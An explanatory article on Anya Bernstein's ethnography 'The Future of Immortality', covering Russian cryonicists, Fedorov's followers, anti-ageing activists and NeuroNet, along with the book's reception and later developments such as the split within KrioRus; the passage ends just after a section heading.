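# Anya Bernstein's "The Future of Immortality" (2019): argument, structure and scholarly reception

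## What is the book about, and how was it researched?

*The Future of Immortality: Remaking Life and Death in Contemporary Russia* (Princeton, 2019), by the Harvard anthropologist Anya Bernstein, is an ethnography of Russians who want to end human death, based on long first-hand acquaintance with them. Its subjects include the owners and clients of a Moscow company that freezes the dead, Orthodox Christians who want science to resurrect everyone who has ever lived, biologists who study ageing, and technologists who hope to connect human brains directly to one another.

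The book opens with a rally for radical life extension at the Karl Marx monument in central Moscow in autumn 2012. Anastasia Gacheva, a literary scholar and Orthodox Christian who directs a museum-library in memory of the philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, shares the platform with Valerija Pride. Pride is an atheist who promotes cryonics, the freezing of the recently dead in the hope that later science can revive them. *Second Transhumanist Political Meeting in Moscow* (2012), a brief notice on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, probably concerns the same event. It describes a gathering of Russian transhumanists on Saturday 22 September opposite the Bolshoi Theatre, where the Marx monument stands.

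Bernstein first met Moscow's cryonicists the following summer, so the scene predates her fieldwork. In *Anya Bernstein*, an interview for the magazine *Sreda*, Eugene Kuchinov brought up the rally, and she discussed its politics without saying how she knew what had happened there. She may have worked from recordings or participants' memories. The alliance on the platform predated 2012. Gacheva had presented Fedorov's philosophy at an international transhumanist conference some years earlier, apparently in 2006. The conference's *Speaker abstracts* also list a talk by James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association on using neurotechnology to improve moral behaviour.

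In her introduction, Bernstein asks what a believer and an atheist could both want from such a campaign, and what "the human" becomes once people treat death as a problem to solve. Talking to Kuchinov, she listed some of the questions this raises, including whether anyone can separate consciousness from the body and digitise it, whether a post-human would need a body at all, and how people might gain control over their bodies and over time. Her subjects give incompatible answers. Some want to go on as the persons they are, while others dream of leaving protein-based life behind and crossing the universe as rays of light. Bernstein (2015) had already argued in *Freeze, Die, Come to Life*, an article that became the book's first chapter, that these groups' quarrels over religion stem from differing assumptions about the human.

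### Fedorov, Cosmism and immortalism

Most of this history goes back to Fedorov (1829–1903), a teacher who became a librarian at Moscow's central library. The Nation's *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia* places him among contemporaries such as the novelist Nikolai Chernyshevsky, who imagined new forms of communal living, and the revolutionaries who wanted to abolish the old class order. Fedorov went much further, proposing a "common cause" in which humanity would unite and use science to resurrect all the dead, without waiting for God to do so at the Last Judgement. He believed that people could avoid the Judgement altogether if they did this work themselves.

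Fedorov held that death divides families, because each generation outlives the one that gave it life, and that the living have a duty to repair the damage by bringing their ancestors back. Everyone must be included, and no one may go first, so people regularly ask his followers whether Hitler would get immortality too. Svetlana Semenova, who edited the first academic collections of Fedorov's works and was Gacheva's mother, answered that resurrection is also transfiguration, in the Christian sense of a change in a person's whole nature, so a resurrected Hitler would repent and become someone else. She refused to have her own body frozen because she did not want to return with only a chosen few. The belief that everyone must be resurrected draws on apocatastasis, the doctrine of universal salvation that the theologian Origen worked out in the third century and the church never adopted.

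Fedorov also wrote an essay on museums, which Bernstein discussed in a separate article rather than in the book. He considered it violent for a museum to keep some people's traces and discard the rest, and he imagined an institution in which everyone would archive their own life and their ancestors' lives. Bernstein told Kuchinov about a man who took this literally. At a celebration of Fedorov's birthday, the man persuaded Gacheva, her assistant and Bernstein to walk with him after dark to a garage due for demolition. He had filled it to the ceiling with bags of old exhibition catalogues and slept on top of them. He regarded the collection as the common cause in practice. Gacheva had no room for the papers in her small library, but she feared what a refusal might do to him.

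Cosmism is a Russian school of thought, descended from Fedorov, that links the defeat of death to the settlement of space. The link is partly practical, because Earth would not have room for everyone who was resurrected. Cosmism was never uniformly Christian. In Bernstein's view, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the pioneer of rocket theory, drew more on theosophy. In 1922 the Biocosmists, a group with roots in Russian anarchism, were making political demands for immortality and freedom of movement in space. The British economist Peter Wiles, a specialist on the Soviet Union, wrote an essay on physical immortality in 1965, decades before the present movement took shape.

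For Bernstein, such episodes help show that Russians began treating immortality as a technical task early on. She argues that this was because Russian philosophy, political writing and popular culture focused far more on the end and purpose of history than on its beginnings, and because the country had no major public battle between creationists and evolutionists.

Ilia Stambler, in the *Introduction* to *A History of Life-extensionism*, describes how biologists outside Russia also raised popular hopes of radical longevity in the decades around 1900. Jacques and Leo Loeb and Alexis Carrel worked on the potential immortality of cells, and Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard and Eugen Steinach worked on hormone treatments. Stambler also lists Elie Metchnikoff, who was born in the Russian Empire and made his career in Paris. None of these researchers proposed bringing back the dead, and that idea,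 more than the wish for a longer life, makes the Russian tradition look unusual.

Bernstein uses the word immortalism for any movement that seeks to end human death, whether by religious means, technical means or both. Transhumanism would be too narrow a term. It refers to a loose international movement that wants technology to free people from biological limits, including ageing and death. Russia's transhumanists are mostly secular, and some are firmly atheist. The Fedorovians, Fedorov's present-day followers, are mostly Orthodox Christians and do not count as transhumanists, although the two groups continually argue, fall out and denounce one another. Bernstein prefers the plural, immortalisms, because she found no single version even within one country. Many of her subjects would dispute outside labels in any case. Gacheva, for example, says of the common cause, "This is not a utopia—this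 is a project."

### From a footnote to Moscow

Bernstein came to the subject through her work on Siberian Buddhism. Her first book, *Religious Bodies Politic* (2013), is about the Buryats, an indigenous people of Siberia. It discusses the Khambo Lama Itigelov, a religious leader who died in 1927 and whose body his followers exhumed in 2002 and found perfectly preserved. Local lamas joked that he was "our Buryat Lenin". The joke led her to the history of Lenin's embalming, and then to the theory that the Bolshevik Leonid Krasin, who first suggested freezing the body, was a follower of Fedorov and hoped for Lenin's resurrection. Bernstein calls herself agnostic about this theory because historians have yet to examine the relevant archives. She was impressed enough by Fedorov to give him a long footnote in her first book's introduction, but then forgot about him for a couple of years.

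The University of Michigan then asked Bernstein to teach a course on the anthropology of death. Her curriculum vitae, Harvard University's *Anya Bernstein* (2026), lists it as a 2011 seminar titled "Anthropology of Death and the Afterlife"; by 2016, at Harvard, the course had become "Anthropology of Death and Immortality". While collecting readings, she found an article by an American medical anthropologist who interpreted cryonics as a typically American practice. The article described customers as mostly white men in technical jobs with libertarian politics, who invest in themselves and pay through life insurance. Bernstein found this interpretation convincing. She also learned that the only cryonics company outside the United States at the time, KrioRus, was in Moscow.

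Bernstein visited the cryonics firm's staff in the summer of 2013, and the visit changed the project. The cryonicists told her to include the Fedorovians, a group she had not known existed. The firm also did not fit the American description very well. Clients often froze relatives and even pets before making plans for themselves, and they talked about care and kinship. The cryonicists said that the state should provide preservation for everybody, as it provides medical insurance, and that they ran a commercial company only because they had no better option.

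### The fieldwork and its limits

Bernstein spent a year and a half on fieldwork in Moscow. Many of the book's observations date from 2015, a year for which her curriculum vitae lists no Harvard teaching. On 24 November 2015 she gave a talk at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, whose notice, *Умри, замри, воскресни* (2015), describes her as in the middle of field research. The talk, which shared its Russian title with her 2015 article, covered disputes within the transhumanist groups, between transhumanists and Fedorovians, and between immortalists and some representatives of Orthodoxy. She was therefore able to test unfinished work on Russian philosophers and bioethicists, which many foreign ethnographers do only after publication.

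Bernstein is a native Russian speaker, so she needed no interpreter, and she studied linguistics at Moscow State University from 1995 to 1997. Her Harvard University profile page, *Anya Bernstein*, lists the people she studied: heads of technology firms, the owners of the cryonics company and their clients, Fedorovians, academic biogerontologists (scientists who study the biology of ageing) and grassroots enthusiasts for neurotechnology. Six of them were her main consultants. Her material also includes the Foresight Fleet, a river voyage on which officials, entrepreneurs and engineers planned Russia's technological future. She used archives as well as fieldwork, according to the project abstract on the American Council of Learned Societies' page *Anya Bernstein*. The council partly funded the work.

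Much of Bernstein's evidence comes from conversations she observed or took part in. She was present when the Fedorovians taught a group of transhumanists, including the confirmed atheist Danila Medvedev of KrioRus, to pronounce "apocatastasis". The group rehearsed in chorus for about fifteen minutes before everyone could say it. She argued with Mikhail Batin, a businessman who funds research on life extension, about whether the movement had any use for the social sciences; he thought biology was enough. After returning to the United States, she kept following the debates on Facebook. In 2017 she was surprised to see some transhumanists there begin to declare loudly that capitalism could not deliver immortality, a development she would have missed if she had relied only on the Moscow interviews.

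This method is good at showing how people reason, whom they quarrel with and which words they borrow from each other. It can also refute generalisations: one well-described group of cryonicists who want state provision is enough to disprove the claim that cryonics must be libertarian everywhere. It cannot establish how many Russians hold such views, or how typical the six consultants are of the wider movement. Bernstein found the Fedorovians through the cryonicists, and such a chain of introductions favours people who already know one another. That may make the contact between believers and atheists look more central to Russian immortalism than a survey would. Interviewing a technology's advocates also does not establish whether the technology will work.

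Bernstein also restricted the study to immortality by scientific and technical means. She gave this as her reason for excluding shamanic ideas when Kuchinov, who found the book rather "Christian", asked about those of the Udmurts, a people of the Volga region. She did include Pavel Luksha and Timour Shchoukine, the founders of the Russian NeuroNet group, although neither is formally an immortalist, because their concern for the survival of humanity as a whole contrasts with the usual wish to preserve a unique person. Fedorov's thought mixes extremely progressive ideas with extremely reactionary ones. His admirers tend to hush up the reactionary ideas, and Bernstein conceded that she plays them down too, so the book does not give a full critical account of his politics.

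The comparison with the United States is the least well-supported part of the book's research design, because Bernstein did her long fieldwork in Russia and her picture of American cryonics began with a single article. She has since taken up the comparison directly in *Human Futures*, a University of Bergen research project she leads with the anthropologist Annelin Eriksen. The project uses six ethnographic case studies to compare ideas and practices of technological immortality in the two countries.

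Her next book also began as a footnote, more than half a page long, in the conclusion of *The Future of Immortality*. The footnote was about Porfiry Bakhmetyev, a scientist of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries who studied suspended animation and speculated about reviving mammoths from the permafrost. Bernstein connected him with the current American campaign to restore extinct species, and then with Pleistocene Park in Arctic Siberia. There the scientist Sergey Zimov and his son Nikita are trying to restore the grassland of the Ice Age, on the theory that grass and large grazing animals will keep the permafrost from thawing. She first travelled to the park in August 2018. *Resurrection is possible not only for people* (Bernstein and Sivkov, 2024), an interview about the new research, returns to Cosmism and its hope of regulating nature. As of April 2026, Harvard University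 listed the book, *Pleistocene Park: Extinction and Eternity in the Russian Arctic*, as forthcoming from Princeton in 2027. One article from the study appeared in *Critical Inquiry* in 2024.

### Outline of the book

The four chapters move from frozen bodies to networked minds.

| Part | First page | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 | The rally, the politics of the future, a short guide to the terms "transhuman" and "posthuman", and the idea of uniting all mortals in one campaign |
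| 1. Freeze, Die, Come to Life: The Many Paths to Immortality | 35 | KrioRus, the Avatar Project for moving minds into artificial bodies, and rival ideas of kinship and the self |
| 2. Our Body Must Become Our Cause, the Common Cause | 81 | The Fedorovians on burial, the body and what they regard as the worship of death |
| 3. Ending Death by Disease: The "War on Aging" | 124 | Biogerontology, the dispute over whether ageing is a disease, and the mixing of science, business and hope |
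| 4. Inside NeuroNet | 165 | Brain-to-brain networks, organised forecasting, and virtual immortality |
| Conclusion: Time. Space. Life. | 211 | The wider themes of the study, with Bakhmetyev and suspended animation |

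## Who are the people in the four chapters, and what do they want?

The people in the four chapters have very different ideas of what a person is. The cryonicists of the first chapter locate the person in the brain, the Fedorovians of the second care about every particle of the body, and the founders of NeuroNet in the fourth expect separate minds to merge. In the abstract of her 2015 Moscow talk for the Institute of Philosophy, Bernstein described the human being as an extremely flexible project, from the esoteric futurism of around 1900 through the Soviet period to today.

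### KrioRus and the frozen

Valerija Pride, who trained as a physicist in Soviet times, founded KrioRus in 2006 with an economist and a biophysicist. They mainly wanted to provide free or cheap cryonics for activists' relatives and pets, and in 2008 Pride froze her mother. The Nation describes an operation with little money that relies mostly on volunteers. The firm stored its clients about an hour outside Moscow, in a simple concrete and metal structure on the plot of a volunteer's country house. At the time of the review, its two dewars (large vacuum-insulated vats) held 71 people from 15 countries, 19 cats, 10 dogs, four birds, four hamsters, two rabbits and a chinchilla.

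Those numbers made KrioRus the third-largest cryonics company in the world. When it froze four people in one month, Pride told Bernstein that society must be ready for cryonics, perhaps because Russians were used to grand projects such as the Soviet Union and space exploration.

Clients arrange in advance for the company to take charge of the body at the moment of death. Staff cool the body to −196 °C, replace its blood with a cryoprotectant (a chemical that limits ice damage) and keep it in a vat until someone invents the technology to repair it. Most scientists doubt this will ever work. As The Nation points out, Bernstein does not mention their doubts, because she is interested in the ideas behind cryonics and not in its medical prospects. Readers who know cryonics only from her book could easily overestimate the clients' chances.

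The cryonicists believe that death happens in stages and is complete only when the body has begun to decompose, so they do not consider their clients fully dead. They also believe the self consists of long-term memories stored in the brain, so KrioRus lets clients choose between freezing the whole body and freezing only the brain. Freezing only the brain costs about 66 percent less. It also helps families avoid quarrels with relatives and priests, since they can bury the body with the signs of the operation concealed. Cryonicists consider this option "more advanced ideologically" because a client who chooses it accepts that the rest of the body is dispensable. Some transhumanists also try to preserve their memories outside the brain. Bernstein told Kuchinov that they constantly record themselves and wear cameras.

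In Russian Orthodox tradition, according to The Nation, the soul leaves the body 40 days after death, and believers are appalled at the idea of storing corpses. Some of the storage site's neighbours fear an invasion of zombies. Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, a joint review of Bernstein's book and Abou Farman's study of American transhumanists, also notes the clergy's strong disapproval. Better freezing methods would not settle this dispute, because the clergy are concerned with the soul that leaves the body, while the cryonicists are concerned with the memories that remain in it.

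### Artificial bodies and shared blood

Dmitry Itskov, a media mogul who calls himself a "modest producer of immortality", hopes to do without the biological body altogether. He founded the 2045 Initiative and heads its Avatar Project, which aims to digitise the human mind and transfer it to a potentially eternal physical medium. The plans include robotic bodies for what Bernstein's 2015 article calls "consciousness transfer", or mind uploading, which remains hypothetical.

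Itskov's plan and brain-only cryonics rest on a similar assumption, that a person is information. According to Public Books, Farman found this assumption among American transhumanists. If it is true, a future technician could restore a damaged frozen brain as long as the information survives among the neurons, and a computer that held the same information would also keep the person alive. The second claim is much harder to accept, because a computer could run the copy while the original person was still alive, and it is difficult to see how both could be the same person.

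Unlike most Russian immortalists, Itskov draws on a New Age form of Buddhism. In *Социокультурные аспекты дискуссий о кибернетическом субстрате*, an article about the cybernetic body as a stage towards immortality, he tried to give his project a much broader ancestry. He argued that its ideas agree with Christian naturalism, Eastern ideas of endless life, and the Cosmism of Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. Such resemblances are easy to find and do not establish that the project grew out of any of these traditions.

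Bernstein also discusses Aleksandr Bogdanov, an early Bolshevik and science fiction writer who investigated in the 1920s whether blood transfusions could rejuvenate the body. He wanted people to exchange blood with one another so that everyone would receive an equal share of society's collective health, an ideal he called "physiological collectivism". He had already imagined this in his popular novel *Red Star* (1908), in which a Russian revolutionary travels to Mars and finds a communist society without inequality in property, health or strength. The Martians exchange blood regularly, which lengthens their lives and breaks down the barriers between them. Bogdanov died after exchanging blood with a student who had tuberculosis.

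Some reviewers treated Bogdanov as a forerunner of companies that sell young people's blood to older customers. The Nation stresses that his scheme was different because each person both gave and received blood. Ambrosia, a Californian company, sold such infusions, and critics saw the rich buying the strength of the poor. Bogdanov was also willing to blur the boundary between bodies, whereas KrioRus and Itskov both want each person to reach the future intact.

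### The Fedorovians and the free place

The Soviet authorities eventually banned Fedorov's writings, partly because of their religious content, and the ban made him attractive to dissidents in the 1960s and 1970s. Svetlana Semenova (1941–2014), a historian of Russian philosophy, wrote about him in samizdat, underground literature that readers copied and passed on by hand. She published the work legally once censorship loosened. Semenova thought Fedorov's ideas were the only meaningful advance in Christianity since antiquity. In the 1980s, as Soviet television broadcast the funerals of one party leader after another, she brought up her teenage daughters to believe firmly in resurrection.

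Gacheva, one of those daughters, now runs the Fedorov Society and its open seminars at the museum-library in southern Moscow. Many participants are elderly, and at least one is occasionally homeless. They support research on life extension but spend most of their time debating philosophy and closely studying Fedorov's texts. The Nation doubts that the movement will survive the pressures of post-Soviet life.

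Gacheva's politics are close to Christian socialism. She told Bernstein that the Soviet Union had encouraged friendship, mutual aid and a collectivist outlook, although her family did not defend the regime and her parents struggled to publish under it. At the 2012 rally she said that communism had failed because "mortal man cannot be made happy".

The Fedorovians also tie the person more closely to the body than the cryonicists do. Semenova believed that every particle of the body carries an imprint of the soul, and she took the discovery of DNA as confirmation. Genetics only partly supports her. Nearly every cell contains a copy of the genome, but identical twins have almost the same genome and are still two people. Her belief helps explain why the Fedorovians care so much about remains. Fedorov expected the living to reassemble their ancestors from bones and even specks of dust, which fits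 the title of one section of Bernstein's chapter, "To Bury Is to Preserve".

The Fedorovians believe in apocatastasis, a universal salvation that includes even the Devil and rules out an eternal hell. Bernstein called it a "not-quite-heresy" and told Kuchinov that its supporters had tried to get it recognized at the early church councils. Kuchinov brought up Pussy Riot, the punk group whose members went to prison for a protest in a Moscow cathedral in 2012. The Fedorovians had condemned the protest, and he suggested that they would put the group last in line for resurrection. Bernstein replied that this would be an odd reading of Fedorov, who wanted everyone to receive immortality at the same time.

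The same principle applied when Semenova was dying and KrioRus offered her a free place in one of its vats. According to The Nation, Gacheva declined on her mother's behalf out of loyalty to Fedorov's vision. Bernstein told Kuchinov that Semenova herself refused. Both accounts could be true if Gacheva was passing on a decision her mother had made. Semenova did not object to freezing itself, but she would not take part until it became a public service for everyone.

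The cryonicists would also prefer universal provision, so the two groups differ mainly over what to do in the meantime. A cryonicist could answer Semenova that freezing her would have harmed nobody, and that later generations could still have resurrected everyone else. Her position makes sense only if going first wrongs those left behind. Fedorov's followers believe it does, because they regard resurrection as a debt the living owe to all the dead.

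### The campaign against ageing

In the third chapter, Bernstein turns to people who want to prevent death by stopping the body from ageing. Mikhail Batin has campaigned for this longer than almost anyone else in Russia. He set up the Science for Life Extension Foundation in 2008 to support research, according to *Building Support for the War Against Aging*, an article on the longevity website Lifespan.io. *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, a profile on the same site, describes him as an activist among scientists and entrepreneurs who has the gloomy air of a revolutionary until he smiles.

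Batin explained his plan in Fight Aging!'s *An Interview with Michael Batin* (2012). He wanted a "mega-project" that would search systematically for the causes of ageing. He did not expect a miracle pill, because ageing depends on many factors and scientists do not yet know them all. He argued for starting immediately because, if people learned within ten years how to live past a hundred, they would have longer to find the next extension. This works only if researchers add years of life faster than people live through them.

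When the interviewer objected to the cost, Batin pointed to Russia's defence budget. He complained that even the United States, which spent about a billion dollars on gerontology, put most of the money into Alzheimer's disease and medical care for the elderly, and little into fundamental research.

Bernstein titled one section of this chapter "Is Aging a Disease?". Calling ageing a disease matters in practice because regulators generally approve drugs for particular conditions, and health systems decide what to pay for on a similar basis. It also helps recruit supporters. The transhumanists told Bernstein that everyone is terminally ill from ageing, and they want to organise as patients do, to demand new drugs as well as access to existing ones. Their favourite example is the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who lobbied governments and pharmaceutical companies and held huge demonstrations. The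 transhumanists complain that they cannot bring thousands of people into the streets.

The biology makes it hard to think of ageing as a single illness. The Insider, a Russian news site, explains that senescent cells, which have stopped dividing, build up with age and release inflammatory substances that harm their neighbours. Senescence also protects against cancer, because it stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing, so a treatment that simply switched it off could replace one cause of death with another. Treating the damage may still be possible, but this trade-off undermines the comparison between ageing and an infection that a doctor can clear from the body.

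Bernstein's publisher asks whether, if ageing is a curable disease, people are morally obliged to end the suffering it causes. The answer may depend less on the word "disease" than the campaigners suppose. Doctors relieve the pain of childbirth without regarding childbirth as an illness, and the suffering of old age could justify treatment in the same way. Calling ageing a disease also doesn't settle whether relieving that suffering requires abolishing death.

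The campaigners also disagree about business. Alexey Turchin, the vice-president of Batin's foundation, often argues that immortality can't be achieved commercially. In the transhumanists' view, competition between pharmaceutical companies would amount to winning grants and laundering money. Batin, who once thought biology was enough, later defined transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation, and Bernstein heard Fedorov's language in this. Batin co-founded Open Longevity with Anastasia Egorova. The group runs citizen-science projects and publishes databases such as Open Genes so that other researchers can use the results.

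The chapter's last section, "A New National Idea", covers the search by Russian officials and commentators for an idea to guide the country after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most of the leading candidates celebrated the past, above all the victory in the Second World War. Some Russians wanted a goal in the future instead, such as a revived space programme or an improved human being. Public Books finds a similar wish among Bernstein's subjects, who hope to recover the prestige that Russian science had in the Sputnik era. Longevity is a convenient national goal because a government can fund research on ageing as ordinary medicine without endorsing resurrection or brain freezing.

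### NeuroNet and the merged mind

The founders of NeuroNet, Pavel Luksha and Timour Shchoukine, want to connect the entire human race through neural interfaces, devices that carry signals between a brain and a machine. Luksha teaches at the Moscow School of Management SKOLKOVO, and Shchoukine is an entrepreneur. Both worked with Itskov at first, and both have drawn on Buddhism, Hinduism and doctrines such as the mystic George Gurdjieff's. Their project belongs to the Foresight Fleet and received funding from Russia's Presidential Council, a kind of official support that KrioRus and the Fedorovians lacked.

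Shchoukine's case for linking brains is largely practical. He thinks communication failures keep people from solving problems, and that linked brains could work on them together. Luksha goes further and expects communities in which people can no longer tell where a thought or emotion came from and "will feel themselves as one body". His inspiration was Tsiolkovsky, who believed human bodies would eventually turn into radiation and merge into a higher, radiant state.

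Luksha's goal goes far beyond Shchoukine's. A faster and richer exchange of signals might help two people understand each other without merging them. Luksha needs the exchange to produce a single consciousness, and better communication alone gives no reason to expect that.

NeuroNet's founders admit that the technology would be dangerous:

- People could no longer hide a tactless thought, which could start conflicts in marriages and even wars.
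- A generation might grow up without learning to read or to communicate in words.
- Hackers could break into a brain and steal its contents.
- Companies and governments would almost certainly abuse the network, and might use it for mind control.

Bernstein found the threat of government abuse particularly alarming because the state sponsoring NeuroNet had jailed citizens over Facebook posts. Luksha told her that humanity had little left to lose, since it would either break through to a new condition or become extinct. Even if those are the only two outcomes, his answer gives people no reason to trust this sponsor with access to their brains.

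Transhumanists reject the collective mind because they want to survive as themselves. If someone dissolved into Luksha's shared consciousness, their thoughts and memories might remain, but no separate person would be left to enjoy the extra years. Luksha and Shchoukine can accept this loss more easily because they care about humanity as a whole. The transhumanists are atheists, but their objection seems "very Christian" to Bernstein because it assumes that immortality means a unique person existing forever.

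The resemblance is real, and the Fedorovians' hope of restoring each individual ancestor depends on the same assumption. But an atheist can make the objection without a Christian inheritance, because anyone who fears their own death has a reason to refuse a procedure that would end their separate existence.

### Since 2019

KrioRus has split between Pride, whom news reports also call Valeria Udalova, and her former partner Danila Medvedev. Jewish World Review's *New World Order* (2021) reports that on 7 September 2021 she broke into a storage facility under his control and loaded containers of bodies onto a truck. Tangermann's *Woman Accused of Stealing Cryogenically Preserved Human Bodies* reports that police cut the operation short. The two now had separate cryonics businesses, and both claimed 50 frozen brains and 26 bodies, according to a later Futurism article. Pride then moved three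 large vessels to an unfinished building in the Tver region, about 170 kilometres from Moscow, according to *Kriorus update*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Medvedev saw a benefit in the fight because it proved that somebody wanted the frozen patients. It also bore out a weakness Bernstein had pointed out to Kuchinov, that transhumanists assume someone will always be there to pour the liquid nitrogen. Demand has continued nonetheless, and RuNews24.ru's *109 россиян заморозили для будущего воскрешения* (2026) put the number of frozen Russians at 109 in October 2026, second only to the United States.

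The Russian state has also taken up longevity. On 14 February 2024 Vladimir Putin announced a national project, "New Health Preservation Technologies", which includes investment in technology to prevent cellular ageing. Meduza's *Who wants to live forever* (2024) reports an official forecast that the project will save 175,000 lives by 2030. The government continued the project during the full-scale war in Ukraine, so the research money Batin had asked for in 2012 came alongside the military spending he had criticised. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Putin and Xi Jinping discussing longer lives, which prompted Albats to question two scientists about the prospect in *Will Putin and Xi live to 150 years?* (2025).

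## What does Bernstein argue about immortalism as a social and political project?

Bernstein called the human "a profoundly plastic project" in the abstract of her 2015 article. If so, the wish to end death need not come with any particular politics or faith. Most of her more specific claims follow from this, and several challenge what other scholars had said about immortalists in the United States.

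### Cryonics, kinship and care

The American article that first persuaded Bernstein drew on fieldwork in the early 2000s, much of it at Alcor, a cryonics company in Arizona. Alcor's customers hoped to get more life in return for their investment, and to gain control over their bodies against both the government and biological time.

According to The Nation, Bernstein argues that KrioRus is profoundly different from the more profit-oriented American companies, partly because it began as a kind of cooperative. She describes its service as "a form of long-term and intergenerational caregiving". Clients rely on people not yet born to maintain the vats and eventually revive them. Those people would fulfill the duty to one's forebears that Fedorov preached.

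Sophie Pinkham, reviewing the book in The Nation, finds this part of the argument "somewhat shaky". She notes that American cryonicists have also concentrated on preserving relatives, especially parents, and that anyone who agrees to be frozen has to trust future generations. She adds that Bernstein mentions American cryonics only in passing.

An early Russian case supports Pinkham. According to the Moscow Times article *frozen brains awaiting their resurrection day*, Daniil Fedorenko told his grandmother, Lidia Ivanovna, about the Cryonics Institute in Michigan, and she willed him her brain. She died unexpectedly, before KrioRus existed, and there was no way to get her body to the United States. The institute instead sent its Russian representative, Danila Medvedev, who later helped to found KrioRus. The shops were closed and the two men could not buy the chemicals they needed, so they asked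 a morgue employee to remove the brain and put it in dry ice. Fedorenko was looking after a relative, as Bernstein's account would predict, but with help from an American organisation.

The fieldwork at Alcor partly supports each side. Some cryonics facilities displayed photographs of their frozen patients to remind staff that these were friends and relatives they might meet again. Fewer than a quarter of Alcor's members were women, and most of those women were the wives, partners, daughters or mothers of men who had joined first. Many members had no children, often because they believed people should devote their resources to themselves. American families did take part, but the people who explained cryonics to the anthropologist talked mainly about the individual.

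Pinkham's objection therefore refutes the idea that freezing relatives sets Russia apart, but it does not affect the difference between Russian and American cryonicists over what society owes the dying. KrioRus staff wanted public provision of cryonics. Bernstein told Kuchinov that no one in America says this, a very broad claim to make without long fieldwork there.

She also told him about American "technoprogressives", democratic or left-wing transhumanists who avoid the word transhumanism because Americans strongly associate it with libertarianism. The French transhumanist association calls itself Technoprog. These groups weaken the contrast between the two countries but strengthen her general point that an interest in defeating death does not determine a person's politics.

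Kinship has remained central to Bernstein's work. Her curriculum vitae (Bernstein 2026) lists two forthcoming pieces on kinship and the end of death, one co-written with Eriksen, and an unfinished article on cryonics as a bond across species.

### History or national character?

Bernstein told Kuchinov that she did not want to exoticise Russia or present it as radically different. She explains the Russian scene through its history, and the tradition might have been much weaker without what a few people happened to do. The Nation recounts that Tsiolkovsky, then young, poor and self-taught, studied in the library where Fedorov worked. Serious journals rejected his proof that spaceflight was possible, but amateur enthusiasts took it up in the 1930s and it became the basis for Soviet rocket design. Nikolai Setnitsky, an economist and philosopher, reprinted the first volume of Fedorov's main work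 at his own expense. Semenova revived the ideas decades later.

Several of Bernstein's findings count against the rival explanation that Russians are temperamentally drawn to grand schemes of collective salvation. Orthodox clergy reject cryonics, and the immortalists cannot agree on what to save. Batin turned towards Fedorov's language of cooperation within four years, which is much too fast for a change in national temperament.

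Cryonics also caught on in the United States first, although early Russian scientists had studied suspended animation and the Soviet state had preserved Lenin's body. The underlying wish was not especially Russian either. *A history of transhumanist thought*, an essay on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's website, quotes Benjamin Franklin's wish, written long before Fedorov was born, to lie in a cask of Madeira with a few friends and wake a hundred years later to see what had become of America.

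These findings rule out a uniform Russian mind, but they do not fully separate the influence of history from that of national character. Bernstein also stresses the persistence and dominance of immortalist ideas in Russia, which someone who believed in national character would also expect. A better test would look at Russians who came to immortalism without contact with Fedorov's ideas, or at foreigners who absorbed those ideas without a Russian upbringing. A study of connected groups in one city cannot provide that comparison.

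Part of her explanation also comes close to restating the question. If Russians took up immortality because their culture was so concerned with the end and purpose of history, that concern still needs explaining, and some people attribute it to national character.

Bernstein also wanted to use Russia to rethink transhumanism elsewhere. She took the idea from the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff, whose "theory from the south" starts from countries that seem peripheral. Starting instead from the "second world", the former communist bloc, she asked how a global movement develops in a place that seems marginal to new technology, and whether developments there anticipate those in other countries. She told Kuchinov that several ideas behind Cosmism and Russian transhumanism were now attracting interest around the world, including dialectical materialism (the official Soviet philosophy) and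 theories of evolution that give cooperation a larger role.

People elsewhere may have reached similar ideas independently, so renewed interest does not show that Russia anticipated anything. In cryonics, influence ran largely from the United States to Russia, as Fedorenko's visit to Michigan suggests. Bernstein does not trace the technoprogressives to Russian influence either. Her approach is more persuasive as a correction to theories that treat American transhumanists as typical of the movement.

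### Is immortalism a religion in disguise?

Bernstein told Kuchinov that the many scholars, most of them American, who describe transhumanism as a new "techno-religion" or a secular eschatology (an account of the end or final goal of history without God) are "somewhat mistaken". She found the same themes in Russia, but she thinks these labels don't cover everything else she found there. Langford uses the second term in *Biopolitics In Extremis* when discussing Farman's book on secular immortality.

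The word "disguise" fits Bernstein's subjects badly, because the Fedorovians are openly religious and Pride is openly atheist. The two groups argue about whether the project needs God, so a scholar who classifies all of immortalism as religion is taking a side in a dispute the immortalists have not settled. Gacheva complained to Bernstein that people in Russia were separating science from religion, so she would presumably object to the classification too.

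Bernstein herself uses the term "secular eschatology". The Nation reports that she applies it to heat death, the nineteenth-century scientific prediction that the universe would eventually run down and become lifeless. The prediction followed from physicists' conclusion that entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, never decreases in a closed system. Darwin found it "an intolerable thought" that all sentient beings would be annihilated after such long progress. Friedrich Engels rejected the prediction in an 1869 letter to Marx, because dialectical materialism required an indestructible universe. Fedorov's project promised to save the individual, humanity and the planet from this fate.

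On this account, immortalism began partly as a reply to a secular eschatology. But a plan to end death forever also gives history a final goal, and Bernstein herself calls transhumanism the latest expression of Russia's interest in such goals. The label "secular eschatology" therefore applies to at least the atheist immortalists. Her better argument against the label is that it doesn't explain why one group wants to resurrect everybody and another wants to preserve a few brains. She still used the term after the book, in the subtitle of her 2022 afterword to a collection on modern death care, "Death and Secular Eschatologies".

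Kuchinov thought the book was too Christian. In his reading, Christianity was common to every immortalism it examined, and atheism was merely Christianity's "secular twin brother". Bernstein answered that Christianity was in the book because of Fedorov, and because scientific and technical immortalism in Russia had mostly grown out of a modernised Christianity. She also named people who drew on other traditions, including Itskov and the founders of NeuroNet.

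Bernstein's answer concedes a good deal to scholars who see religion beneath the movement's surface. They have a reasonable case if most of the movement has Christian origins and its atheists defend what she considers a Christian idea of the person. She can still deny that these origins determine what the movement is today. Many hospitals also began as Christian institutions, but patients can use them without sharing the founders' faith.

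### A movement of mortals

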